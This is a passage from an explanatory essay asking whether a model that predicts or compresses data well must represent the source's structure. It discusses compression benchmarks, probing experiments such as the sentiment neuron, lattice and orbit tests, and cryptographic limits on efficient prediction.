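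The correlation between compression and benchmark scores depends on the corpus. When Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with compression of ordinary web pages, or knowledge scores with compression of code, the correlation was much weaker. Matching the corpus more closely to the test strengthened it. For MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the correlation was −0.89 with web pages and −0.93 with textbooks. For arithmetic problems that the models solved by writing programs, a mixture of code and mathematics papers gave a stronger correlation than either alone. A single compression score therefore doesn't rank models for every purpose, because the text has to draw on the ability in question.

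Overlap with training data can distort compression results. If a model was trained on the text it is asked to compress, its bits per character will be too low. This affects the result that Chinchilla compressed enwik9 to 8.3% of its original size, because enwik9 is Wikipedia text and Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia. A total that counted the model's weights would include the space used to store any memorized text, but the raw percentage leaves it out.

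If a model was trained on the test questions, its scores will be higher than its compression predicts. Huang and colleagues checked for this using the fifth of the tokens in each question to which a model gave the lowest probability. If even those tokens have high probability, the model was probably trained on the question. Alibaba's Qwen models gave them unusually high probability on two mathematics tests, so the study left these models out of the fit for mathematics, where they scored above the line. DeepSeek's code models also scored above the line on two programming tests. Huang and colleagues suspected that the models had been trained on similar tasks but had no reliable way to check.

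The study used only base models, which are trained solely to predict the next token. Developers usually train a model further to follow instructions, and it then predicts good answers to requests rather than arbitrary text. This can make the model more useful but worse at compression, so for the assistants people use, the correlation is at best evidence about an earlier stage of training.

### Asking for a program

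A next-token predictor compresses text through its probabilities. *The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng et al., ICLR 2025) tests models in a way closer to Kolmogorov's definition. The model receives a sequence and has to write the shortest program it can to output it. Recovering the sequence takes only the program and something to run it on, so the model's size doesn't count toward the compressed length.

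The two methods can give very different results on the same data. For example, a predictor that finds no pattern in the central column of the cellular automaton rule 30 uses one bit per cell to encode it. A model that recognises the rule can write a few lines of code that print a million cells.

Yoran and colleagues used audio, text, DNA and sequences they generated from random programs. The test's designers can generate as many new sequences as they like, which a model is unlikely to have seen in training, and a short program that prints the right output is hard to fake. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, two leading models of 2024, did poorly on both the natural and the generated sequences. Models that the researchers trained on generated sequences compressed such sequences better than earlier methods did, but the improvement carried over poorly to real data.

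The models may have failed because they missed the regularities, or because they could use them in forecasts but not state them as code. Audio and DNA also contain a lot of noise, which a program must store to print the data exactly, so even a perfect programmer might save little. For sequences generated by short programs, however, a short program that prints them certainly exists.

### What a smaller total reveals

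A record in these contests is solid evidence that the program uses regularities in the file. Only a tiny fraction of billion-byte files can be compressed to 110 million bytes, so the saving cannot be luck. But the total size does not show which regularities the program uses, because a byte saved through the order of the articles counts as much as a byte saved through grammar.

Comparing these programs with people is harder. Mahoney estimated the entropy of English at about one bit per character, with perhaps another quarter of a bit for punctuation and capitals, and said that matching human prediction on enwik9 would solve the problem of building a language model. By 2019 the program phda9 had already compressed the file to 0.93 bits per character, which is below that estimate. But enwik9 contains tags and tables that are much easier to predict than prose, so the human figure for this file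 may also be lower. Measuring it would require people to play Shannon's guessing game on enwik9.

Total compressed size is also too coarse to show most particular abilities. In Hutter's example of the missing word "two", a reader fills the gap by counting the items that follow. If a program that cannot count gives "two" a probability of one eighth, and one that can gives it nearly one, counting saves about three bits. The minimum improvement for a prize is 1% of the record, or about 8.9 million bits, so counting alone would win the prize only if the file had almost three million such gaps. A program could learn to count and barely move in the ranking, while sorting the articles better could move it up several places. To find out whether a program can count, someone has to examine its predictions at the gaps.

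## Whether a good predictor must represent the regularities it exploits

A program that correctly filled every gap like Hutter's missing "two" would have to contain something that counts. Premise 3 requires only that. People who rely on the argument usually want to conclude more, for instance that the program has a notion of number it could apply elsewhere. The word "represent" covers at least three claims, which need different evidence.

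### Three senses of "represent"

A regularity is readable if an observer can work it out from the predictor's internal state. A coin's bias, for example, is readable from the two counts that Laplace's rule keeps. For neural networks, researchers usually test this with a linear probe, a formula that estimates some quantity, such as the position of a chess piece, from a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers. The formula has to be simple because the moves the network has read already determine where the piece is. A clever enough observer could work out the position from the moves alone, so success would reveal nothing about the network.

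A predictor uses a regularity if its forecasts depend on it. To test this, researchers change the part of the state that seems to carry the regularity and check whether the forecasts change to match. Information can be readable from the state without being used, because a network may compute something that has no effect on its output.

A regularity is transferable if the predictor organises what it has learned by the source's variables and can use those variables for other tasks. For example, someone who knows where the chess pieces stand can predict the next move and also say which side has more pawns. Researchers test this by giving the predictor only a few examples of a new task that depends on the same variables.

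Premise 3 supports only a claim about use. The conclusion that a good predictor represents its source sounds like a claim about transfer, so most of the dispute is about whether use leads to transfer.

### The sentiment neuron

Early evidence came from OpenAI. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews, solely to predict the next byte. After a month of training, it averaged 1.12 bits per byte. Its state was 4,096 numbers, which it updated after each byte.

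The researchers then looked for information about whether a review was favourable, which the training data did not label. One of the 4,096 numbers tracked it almost by itself. On a standard set of film reviews, a threshold on this number alone classified 92.3% correctly, compared with 92.9% for a classifier using all 4,096 numbers. When the researchers held the number at its positive or negative extreme while the network generated text, it wrote mostly favourable or mostly unfavourable reviews, which showed that the network used the number to produce its output.

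The network's state was also useful for classifying other kinds of text, within limits. On sentences from film reviews, a classifier built on it matched some earlier systems after a dozen labelled examples, and with the full set of labels it scored 91.8%, beating the previous record of 90.2%. On Yelp's reviews of businesses, it did slightly worse than a simple classifier that used common word sequences. It did poorly at judging how closely two descriptions of pictures were related, which Radford and colleagues suggest was because the network was trained only on product reviews.

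Compression explains why the network learned about sentiment. An angry review is more likely to contain "waste of money", so tracking tone shortens the code. But compression does not explain why the network stored sentiment in a single number. The network could have made the same predictions with sentiment spread across hundreds of numbers, in a form that no simple probe would find.

### Compressing two files together

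In his 2023 talk, Sutskever uses joint compression to give a more general reason to expect transfer. If C(X) is the compressed length of a file X, and C(XY) is the length of X and Y compressed as one file, then compressing them together saves C(X) + C(Y) − C(XY).

The claim that this saving measures the files' shared structure can be made precise for the ideal compressor. Let K(Y|X) be the length of the shortest program that outputs Y given X as input. The saving is K(Y) − K(Y|X), up to a term logarithmic in the files' complexity. No other compressor can use X to produce a substantially shorter code for Y.

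For example, let X be a library of English books, and let Y be another English book in which a fixed table replaces each letter with a different one. If a compressor handles Y alone, it has to use space for everything it learns about English. If it compresses Y together with X, Y adds only the table, which takes log₂ 26! ≈ 88 bits, and the text at the rate for ordinary English. A compressor that achieves this saving has in effect broken the cipher.

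If raw text X contains nothing relevant to a task Y, even an ideal compressor saves nothing by compressing the two together. As a test outside language, Sutskever described a 2020 OpenAI experiment in which Transformers learned to predict the next pixel of an image. The better a network predicted pixels, the better a linear probe could identify what the image showed from the network's state. The results came close to those of the best methods that learned without labels, but did not match them.

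The argument concerns the length of the code, so it doesn't show how the compressor stores what it has learned. In the same talk, Sutskever acknowledged that the theory does not explain why linear probes work.

A second gap between the ideal compressor and a trained network is that the network loses access to X. The program in K(Y|X) can search X for whatever matters for Y. A network trained on X and then on Y has only its weights when it reaches Y, and those keep what helped to predict X. The weights may therefore lack information in X that barely helped to predict X but is essential for Y. Joint compression would avoid this problem because the compressor could use both files to select what to keep.

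### Lookup tables

A lookup table that stores enwik9 predicts every byte with certainty, so its log loss on the file is zero, but it contains no grammar beyond what is in the text. A predictor can therefore be perfect on a known dataset without representing the source that produced it.

Compression contests exclude a lookup table of the whole data by counting the program's size. A test on new data also excludes it, because the table has no entries for that data. Neither rule excludes partial tables. A list of common phrases saves more space than it takes up, and Lempel-Ziv coding compresses the flips of a biased coin well even though it keeps thousands of separate estimates of the coin's single bias.

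New data limit what a table can predict. Suppose a frog starts on the first of five lily pads in a row, and at each step hops left, hops right or stays put, without leaving the row. There are more than 10⁴³ possible sequences of a hundred steps. A predictor that knows which moves are possible after every such sequence cannot have stored them all, so it must treat many different histories alike. A system organised by the source's own variable, the frog's position, would treat two histories alike exactly when they leave the frog on the same pad. The lattice test described below examines whether trained networks do this.

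### Two mechanisms with the same output

The next objection applies even to a perfect predictor with unlimited data. Suppose a machine has two lights. Machine A tosses a fair coin to decide whether the left light is on, then sets the right light to match it nine times in ten. Machine B does the reverse, tossing the coin for the right light and setting the left one to match. Both machines produce the following records:

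| Left | Right | Probability, machine A | Probability, machine B |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| On | Off | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Off | On | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Off | Off | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The best possible log loss is 1.469 bits per record for either machine. No amount of data of this kind can distinguish the machines, and neither can description length, since the two programs are equally long. The machines behave differently only when someone interferes. If an engineer jams the left light on, the right light comes on 90% of the time in machine A and 50% in machine B.

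A similar problem affects attempts to find the separate factors behind a set of images. Suppose a program draws discs and chooses each one's position and size independently, from identical bell curves in suitable units. Let u = (position + size)/√2 and v = (position − size)/√2. These are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A second program could choose u and v and calculate the position and size from them, and it would draw the same pictures with the same probabilities. In the second program, changing u alone changes both the position and the size.

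Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that any two or more independent factors with a probability density can be scrambled in infinitely many ways so that every new factor depends on every old one while their distribution stays the same. A method given only the images therefore cannot determine which set of factors generated them. It can recover the right set only if its designers build in assumptions that happen to suit the data.

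The theorem leaves open whether ordinary methods already contain suitable assumptions. To find out, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 networks on seven image collections. They used six variants of one kind of generative image model, each designed to give every factor its own internal number. The random starting point and the training settings affected the result more than the choice of variant. The researchers also found no way to pick out the good networks without knowing the true factors, and no evidence that separating the factors made later tasks easier to learn.

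Premise 4 is therefore too strong if "how the source works" means its mechanism. Good prediction can at most determine the distribution of the data. Choosing among the mechanisms that produce this distribution requires either a preference for some kinds of program over others or a different kind of data, such as records of what happened when someone jammed a light.

### The price of a regularity

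A predictor can also do well without representing a regularity that is in the data, because storing it takes space. Suppose a regularity takes 10,000 bits to state and saves half a bit each time it applies. Storing it shortens the total code only after 20,000 uses. If it applies once every thousand characters, that takes 20 million characters, so the shortest code for enwik9, which has about a billion characters, would include it. If it applies once every million characters, that takes 20 billion, so the shortest code would leave it out.

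This suggests an order in which a predictor should learn things, which Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) work out for language models in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*. In their simplified source, each sentence combines a fact with a grammatical pattern that expresses it. The grammar has a fixed number of parameters, but the number of facts grows as more text arrives, and a few facts come up constantly while most are rare.

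They prove that after N sentences, the number of extra bits per sentence that an ideal learner needs is at most of the order of

(grammar)/N + (knowledge)/N^(1−α),

ignoring logarithms, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when there are more rare facts. If α is one half, a hundred times as much text cuts the grammar term by a factor of 100 and the knowledge term by only 10. Grammar appears in every sentence, so it pays for itself early. Facts follow roughly in order of frequency.

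A second theorem covers models that can store only C bits. Such a model does best by storing the common facts and leaving out the rare ones, and its remaining loss shrinks as C^(1−1/α). When α is one half, doubling the capacity halves that loss. Pan and colleagues tested this on texts about invented people, some of whom appeared much more often than others. Networks of each size failed to learn facts that appeared below a certain frequency and gave made-up answers instead, however long they trained. This threshold was lower for larger networks.

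In a code of unlimited length, a fact is worth storing if it saves at least as many bits as it takes to store. In a network of fixed size, it must also save more bits than whatever it would displace, so a network can fail to learn a fact that appears many times in its training data. The experiments used artificial text, and the second theorem assumes a model built with full knowledge of the source, so the exponents may not carry over to real language models. The ordering by frequency is a safer prediction because it follows from comparing the bits a fact saves with the bits needed to store it.

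### Testing transfer on a row of positions

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, designed a test of transfer. One of their sources was the row of positions described above, which they call a lattice. (The comparison with a frog on lily pads is Vafa's, in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025).) The test has four steps:

1. Train a network to predict the next move until it does so well.
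2. Invent a task by giving each position a random label, 0 or 1, and show the network 100 sequences with the label of the position where each one ends.
3. Train the network further on this task and record the labels it gives to new sequences.
4. Repeat with 100 invented tasks.

If the network organises sequences by position, it should give the same label to two sequences that end in the same position, and often different labels to two that end in different positions. The researchers scored both properties on a scale from 0, for an uninformative network, to 1. They preferred this test to a probe because a probe can read many quantities from a network's state without showing which ones the network uses.

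The networks trained on 10 million moves. With five positions, the move to which each network gave the highest probability was legal every time. The table gives the scores for five kinds of network before and after training to predict moves.

| Network | Same position, same label | Different positions, different labels |
|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 |
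| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 |

Learning to predict helped every network give the same label to sequences that end in the same position, but none came close to a perfect score. Scores were high with two or three positions and fell as the row grew longer.

The Transformer did worst. A possible reason, which Vafa and colleagues did not test, is that the other four networks process one move at a time and must carry the position forward in their state. A Transformer has access to the whole sequence so far at every step and can compute only what the next prediction requires.

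The networks' mistakes also fit what log loss rewards. All three moves are legal from the second, third and fourth positions, so a network can predict the next legal move without telling these positions apart. Every network was more likely to confuse two positions with the same legal moves than two with different ones. Networks trained on the board game Othello showed the same pattern. After training on 20 million games, their preferred move was legal at least 99% of the time. When the researchers trained a network to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the real one.

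Some of the Othello results are more favourable to prediction. On a new task, saying which colour had more pieces on the board, the Transformer reached 75% accuracy with no earlier training and 96% after learning to predict moves. So it had learned a great deal that transferred, even though it scored no better than an untrained network on the test of transfer. Transfer is a matter of degree, and a network can learn enough about the board for one task but too little for another.

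### Kepler without Newton

For the second main test, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a Transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. On solar systems it had not seen, its forecasts explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

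They then tested whether the network had learned Newton's law, under which the sun's pull on a planet is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance. They trained it further on the correct force at 1% of the points in our own solar system's orbits, and it forecast the remaining forces poorly. In a larger version with 10,000 solar systems, they took the network's forecasts for five samples of solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fit each sample. The program found five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law in all five samples, so the task was feasible.

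Three leading language models of mid-2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took a smaller version of the test. Each received an orbit of 450 points with the force given at 10 of them, and had to fill in the rest without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor, although the models' training text contains plenty of physics.

In Sutskever's terms, the orbits are X and the forces are Y. The way a planet's path bends determines the force on it, up to the planet's mass, so the ideal compressor would need few extra bits for Y once it had X. The trained network fell far short of this. That is evidence about one way of training networks and does not contradict the theorem about ideal compressors. Vafa drew a similar distinction in telling MIT that the team was asking whether models had so far made the step from prediction to a model of the world, not whether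 they could.

The test is also harsher on the network than it first appears. The program that generated the orbits left out the planets' pull on each other and solved Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at any time. Once a predictor has learned the ellipse and the timing, the law of gravity saves almost no bits on these data. By the accounting above, training gives a network no reason to represent a regularity that saves no further bits, even if it would be useful elsewhere.

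Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the data were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had rounded each coordinate to one of 7,000 values and treated each value as a separate word, so nothing in the encoding indicated that neighbouring values were close together. A linear probe of the trained network recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, where 1 would be perfect, and a circular orbit came out blurred. A network that cannot measure distance accurately is unlikely to learn a law that depends on it.

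Liu and colleagues gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the networks to recover from small errors. They then varied how many past positions a network could see. Newton's law gives the next position from the last two:

next ≈ 2 × current − previous + (time step)² × acceleration.

A network given only two positions needs the acceleration, which is proportional to the force, to predict the next one. A linear probe recovered the force from such a network with an R² of about 0.999, and the shape of the ellipse with about 0.9. For a network given 100 positions, the R² was about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse.

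The same source led to two different internal descriptions, depending on how many positions the designers let the network see. The network that saw more positions also predicted better, because many noisy positions determine an ellipse more accurately than two determine a force. In this experiment, choosing the network with the lowest prediction error would have meant choosing Kepler's description over Newton's.

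This study's evidence comes from probes, so it shows what can be read from a network's activations. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that computes forces would cope better with situations unlike its training data. Testing this would mean giving both networks new tasks with few examples, as Vafa and colleagues did with theirs.

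## Sources that no efficient predictor can learn

If one-way functions exist, a short program can generate data that no predictor running in a reasonable time can predict better than by tossing a coin. Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist, but nobody has proved it. Changing the encoding of the data helped the networks that predicted orbits without learning the force behind them, but it would not help a predictor here.

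### One-way functions and pseudorandom generators

A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in well under a millisecond, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. A one-way function f is similarly easy to compute but hard to invert. An efficient program, meaning one whose running time grows at most polynomially with the size of its input, can compute f(x) from x. But if we pick x at random and give any efficient program only f(x), its chance of finding an input with that output is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than 1/nᶜ for every c as the length n of x grows.

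According to Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, most candidate one-way functions come from factoring, discrete logarithms and lattice problems. A large quantum computer could break many of those based on factoring and discrete logarithms. A proof that any one-way function exists would prove that P ≠ NP, the best-known open problem in computer science, so few people expect one soon.

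A pseudorandom generator makes a long string from a short seed, and its output must pass every efficient test. A test is a program that reads a string and outputs 0 or 1. The generator passes if how often the test outputs 1 differs only negligibly between the generator's strings and fair coin tosses.

Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Michael Luby proved that any one-way function can be turned into a pseudorandom generator. The construction is simplest when the one-way function f reshuffles the n-bit strings, so that each string is the output of exactly one input. If the seed s is random, so is f(s). Choose some of the positions in s at random and take the parity of the bits there, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Oded Goldreich and Levin proved that if f is one-way, no efficient program that knows f(s) and the chosen positions can guess this parity correctly noticeably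 more than half the time. The parity is one extra bit that looks random. Each further application of f gives another such bit, so a million applications give a million bits.

### Yao's equivalence

Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that a generator passes every efficient test of randomness exactly when no efficient predictor, given the earlier bits of its output, can guess the next bit correctly with probability noticeably above one half.

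A successful predictor can easily be used to test whether a string came from a generator or is random, by running it on the string and counting its correct guesses. Turning a test into a predictor is harder, because the test gives only one result for a whole string, while the predictor must guess a single bit. For example, a test might output 1 on 60% of a generator's million-bit strings and on 50% of random ones.

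1. Make mixed strings that take their first i bits from the generator and the rest from coin tosses. With i = 0 the string is all tosses, and with i = 1,000,000 it comes entirely from the generator.
2. As i goes from 0 to a million, the test's rate climbs from 50% to 60%, so at some step it climbs by at least one ten-millionth. The strings before and after this step differ only in whether bit i is a toss or the generator's own bit.
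3. To predict bit i from the bits before it, toss a coin for bit i and for every later bit, and run the test. If it outputs 1, guess the tossed value. If it outputs 0, guess the opposite.

This predictor is right with probability 1/2 plus the size of the climb, or at least 50.00001%. The definition of a pseudorandom generator rules out even so small an advantage, because the advantage is a fixed fraction divided by the length of the string, which is not negligible in the technical sense.

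### A million bits from a 128-bit seed

Suppose a generator stretches a 128-bit seed to a million bits. The seed, the string's length and the generator's program are enough to describe any of its strings exactly. The seed and length take less than 200 bits. The program might take 10,000 more, but it is the same for every seed. If the seed is random, the entropy of the source is at most 128 bits, and a predictor with unlimited time would have a total log loss of about that much. It would run the generator on every seed and discard those that disagree with the data. After about 150 bits, almost certainly only one seed would be left, and the predictor could then predict the remaining 999,850 bits exactly.

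An efficient predictor's total surprise on a million-bit string from the generator is about a million bits. By the earlier limit on lucky savings, a fixed predictor has less than one chance in a million of saving 20 bits on fair coin tosses. Checking whether the predictor's total surprise is below 999,980 bits is therefore an efficient test that random strings almost never pass. If the generator's strings passed noticeably more often, the test would distinguish them from random strings, which no efficient test can do. Mazor and colleagues use a test of this kind to prove that efficient language models must do badly on certain sources.

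These definitions concern seeds of growing length, so for a fixed length such as 128 bits, "efficient" has to mean something like "unable to try all 2¹²⁸ seeds". At a billion billion seeds a second, trying them all would take about ten trillion years.

Even if the predictor has the generator's program and has trained on any practical number of earlier strings, each from a fresh seed, it still needs a million bits to encode the next one. A predictor that gives every bit a probability of one half does as well as any efficient predictor can, and it represents nothing about the generator. Premise 2 of the argument from prediction to structure, that the shortest code uses every regularity, still holds for this string, but nothing that could be built can find that code.

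### Formulae, automata and parity with noise

Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed in 1989 that the same kind of limit applies even to learning Boolean formulae and finite automata, which are among the simplest models of computation. In their examples, the input is an encrypted message and the label is one bit of the original. Anyone with the public key can make as many labelled examples as they like by choosing messages and encrypting them. A learner that could label new examples slightly better than chance would therefore let anyone attack the cipher. With the secret key, a formula of moderate size can decrypt the message, provided the example includes some intermediate results that anybody can compute. A finite automaton can do it too if the example repeats the input many times. The limit holds however the learner represents what it has learned.

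This is consistent with the guarantee that Lempel-Ziv coding eventually predicts as well as any finite-state machine, because getting there can take an enormous amount of data. Suppose an automaton has a thousand states and one bit in every thousand is a label. Guessing the labels at random raises the overall error rate by only 0.0005, and the bound given earlier falls below that once the predictor uses contexts of about 14 million bits. Filling in contexts that long takes something like 2^(14,000,000) bits of data.

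In parity with noise, which involves no cipher, each record has 1,000 random bits followed by the parity of a secret subset of them, and one time in ten the parity is flipped. Without the flips, linear algebra could recover the subset from a little over a thousand records. With the flips, this works only on a set of about a thousand records whose parities are all correct, and a given set of a thousand meets that condition with probability about 10^(−46). A learner with unlimited time could still identify the subset from about 2,000 noisy records. But nobody has found an efficient method, and cryptographers have built ciphers on the assumption that there isn't one.

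Knowing the subset reduces the log loss only from 1,001 bits per record to 1,000.47. A predictor can therefore come within 0.06% of the best possible log loss on this source without learning its only regularity.

In 1994 Kearns and five colleagues used parity with noise to argue that some sources driven by small finite automata are hard to learn. They also distinguished learning to generate a source's data from learning to evaluate the probability of a given string, and gave an example, resting on a cryptographic assumption, where the first is feasible and the second is not. The million-bit source shows why the two can come apart. Anyone with the generator's program can pick a seed and produce a perfect new sample, but to give the right probability to a string someone else hands over, one has to know whether any seed produces it. A next-symbol predictor has to evaluate, because multiplying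 its forecasts gives the probability of the whole string. (Moni Naor later found sources for which evaluating is the easier of the two.)

### If one-way functions do not exist

If the conjecture is false, every efficient source would be easy to predict. Impagliazzo and Luby proved the central step in showing this in 1989. An efficient source is a program that turns coin tosses into data. To predict the next bit, a predictor could sample coin tosses that produce the data seen so far, run the program on them and look at the bit that follows. Repeating this a thousand times and counting how often that bit is 1 would give its probability to within a couple of percentage points.

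The tosses have to be chosen at random from all those that fit, or the count would be biased, but inverting a function only means finding some input that fits. Impagliazzo and Luby solved this problem by adding to the function's output a few scrambled bits of information about the tosses, which narrow the possibilities to roughly one. An algorithm that inverts this enlarged function can find random tosses that fit. So if one-way functions do not exist, every efficient source with a known program has an efficient predictor that is as close to optimal as we like, apart from rare failures.

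A learner usually doesn't know the source's program. Impagliazzo and Levin (1990), in *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances*, extended the result to an unknown source that runs within a known polynomial time, and concluded that "universal extrapolation is possible precisely when cryptography is not". They had in mind a version of Solomonoff's predictor that runs random programs for a limited time, but gave few details of the algorithm.

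*Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2023) gives a full proof. Its learner handles a source with a hidden state of s bits that changes as the source runs. After on the order of s/(ε²δ) observations, the learner's forecast at a randomly chosen step is within ε of the true distribution with probability 1 − δ. For s = 128 and ε = δ = 0.1, that is on the order of 128,000 observations. If one-way functions don't exist, the learner could therefore predict the generator above accurately from early in its million bits.

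Hirahara and Nanashima's title refers to Pessiland, one of five possible worlds that Impagliazzo described in 1995. In Pessiland, many search problems are hard on typical cases, but one-way functions don't exist, so cryptographers can't use that hardness. Hirahara and Nanashima's result means that machine learning would work well there. No one has proved that we don't live in Pessiland.

### The shortest program that finishes in time

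Kolmogorov complexity becomes computable if the programs have a time limit. The time-bounded complexity Kᵗ(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps, where t is a polynomial in the length of x. A computer can find it by trying every program no longer than x, which takes exponential time.

Liu and Pass proved that one-way functions exist if and only if this quantity is mildly hard to compute on average, meaning that every efficient program gets it wrong on at least some inverse-polynomial fraction (such as 1/n³) of the n-bit strings. Most strings have no description much shorter than themselves, so a program that always outputs n is nearly always correct to within a few bits. The hard part is recognizing the rare strings that do have a much shorter description.

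The proof of one direction uses the function that takes a length ℓ and a program of that length, runs the program for t steps, and outputs ℓ and whatever the program printed. Someone who could invert this function could find the shortest program that prints a string x within t steps by trying ℓ = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the inversion succeeds. So if Kᵗ is hard to compute, this function is hard to invert.

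In the other direction, a program that computed Kᵗ correctly on every string could distinguish any pseudorandom generator's outputs from random strings, because the outputs have short descriptions and random strings don't. But a program allowed a few errors might make all of them on the generator's outputs, which are a tiny fraction of all strings. Liu and Pass avoided this problem by using a generator that stretches its seed only slightly and keeps almost all of the seed's entropy. Its outputs are spread so widely that a program with few errors must be right about many of them.

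The quantity in this theorem is close to what compression contests measure, the length of the shortest program that restores a file in a reasonable time. A general method for finding it, even one that failed on a small share of strings, would break all ordinary cryptography. Hirahara and Nanashima also show, in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, that if time-bounded complexity is tractable, there is an efficient counterpart of Solomonoff's predictor.

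### Transformers and weak generators

Many of the generators in everyday software were built for speed rather than secrecy, so a network has some chance of learning them. The simplest kind, a linear congruential generator, computes each number from the last as

next = (a × current + c) mod m,

where "mod m" means the remainder after dividing by m. With a = 5, c = 3 and m = 8, starting from 0, it gives 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, 7, 6, 1 and then repeats. The numbers alternate between even and odd, and their remainders after division by 4 go 0, 3, 2, 1, 0, 3, 2, 1. Whenever m is a power of 2 and the generator has its longest possible period, the lowest binary digit repeats every two steps, the lowest two digits every four, and so on.

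Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained Transformers on such sequences and tested them on unseen values of a and c. With m fixed, the networks learned generators up to m = 2³². A single-layer network was enough for m = 2048, and the researchers worked out its method. To predict the next number, it looks back by the largest power of two that fits within the sequence so far, copies the low digits from there, and uses other earlier numbers to work out the high digits. Its accuracy therefore jumps at positions 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. When the researchers blocked all but the strongest of these backward links, the network could still copy the low digits but could no longer predict the high ones, so its predictions depended on these links.

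The network had found a real regularity, but there is a shorter way to the answer. If m is known, three numbers are enough to recover a and c by algebra. In the example, the differences between the first three numbers are 3 and −1, so a must satisfy 3a = −1 mod 8, which gives a = 5. The number of examples the networks needed, however, grew roughly as the fourth root of m.

Permuted congruential generators make prediction harder by hiding the linear sequence and publishing only a scrambled part of each number. In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) trained networks of up to 50 million parameters on up to five billion tokens from these generators. The networks again worked on unseen values of a and c, whereas published attacks assume that a is known. With m = 2¹⁶ and one type of generator, their predictions were nearly perfect after 128 numbers. Even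 when a simpler generator revealed only one bit of each hidden number, a network was right 95% of the time by the 256th output.

The largest m tested was 2²². From 2²⁰ upwards, the loss stopped falling early in training and stayed flat for the rest of the training budget, unless the network started from weights trained on a smaller m and was trained on some of that easier data at first. The number of outputs a network needed in its context to reach 90% accuracy grew as half the square root of m, which is 1,024 for m = 2²². The default generator in NumPy, a widely used numerical library, has m = 2¹²⁸. If the same rule held, a network would need about 9 × 10¹⁸ outputs before it could predict the next one. The context needed grows exponentially with the number of bits of hidden state, because each extra bit doubles m and so every two extra bits double its square root.

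A network also does not necessarily improve on what mathematicians already know. *Software Platform for Hybrid Pseudo-Random Sequence Generation and Predictability Analysis* (2026) describes a network trained on the Mersenne Twister, a popular generator that simple algebra can predict. The network's weights showed that it had fitted the known formula exactly, and there was no gain in speed.

None of the generators in these experiments is cryptographically secure, so the results neither confirm the theorems nor cast doubt on them. They do show that a string can pass ordinary statistical tests of randomness and still be learnable, so a string that looks random or that gzip can't compress is weak evidence that its source can't be learned.

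### Are natural sources like this?

One objection is that weather is not encrypted and people write to be understood. The theorems show only that some efficient sources are unpredictable, not that common ones are. On this view, the cryptographic examples illustrate only the worst case, and a good predictor of real data will have found most of the structure in that data.

I think this is mostly right about text, with some exceptions that are easy to underrate.

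Ordinary files contain cryptographic output. Finzi and colleagues give randomly generated access keys and hashes in configuration files as examples. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a longer file. Every efficient predictor has a loss of about 160 bits on a hash of 40 hexadecimal digits, unless the original file appears earlier in the data. Such strings raise the lowest loss that any real predictor can reach, but they make up a small part of most text.

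A source can also be hard to predict without anyone designing it to be. In parity with noise, the rule is to add up some of the bits and sometimes get the answer wrong, and a natural process could follow a rule like that. Impagliazzo and Levin discuss sources whose data an efficient program can generate but whose probabilities it cannot compute. They write that these sources may look strange but are "precisely the type which can be generated by realistic algorithms". Nobody knows how much of biology or economics behaves this way. A scientist who met such a process would see noise, and so would have no reason to report it.

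A defender of the argument from prediction to structure can reply that a regularity no efficient observer can detect makes no difference to any efficient observer. For pseudorandom strings this is close to a theorem. Finzi and colleagues give the example of quicksort, a sorting program that makes random choices as it runs. If quicksort took measurably longer with pseudorandom choices than with truly random ones, timing it would be an efficient way to tell the two apart, which pseudorandomness rules out.

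The reply works only for observers who don't know the secret. Someone who learns the 128-bit seed can generate the whole million-bit string, and someone who learns the subset in the parity example can immediately predict the labels. The regularity was there all along, but the best efficient predictor captured none of it. For the same reason, measures of structure designed for observers with limited computation give such data a score near zero.

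## Turning an efficient compressor into an efficient predictor

Every code defines a predictor, but the conversion given earlier adds up 2^(−length) over all the strings that begin with the symbols seen so far. If 300 bits are still to come, that sum has 2³⁰⁰ terms. So a compressor that runs in a second may define a predictor that is infeasible to compute.

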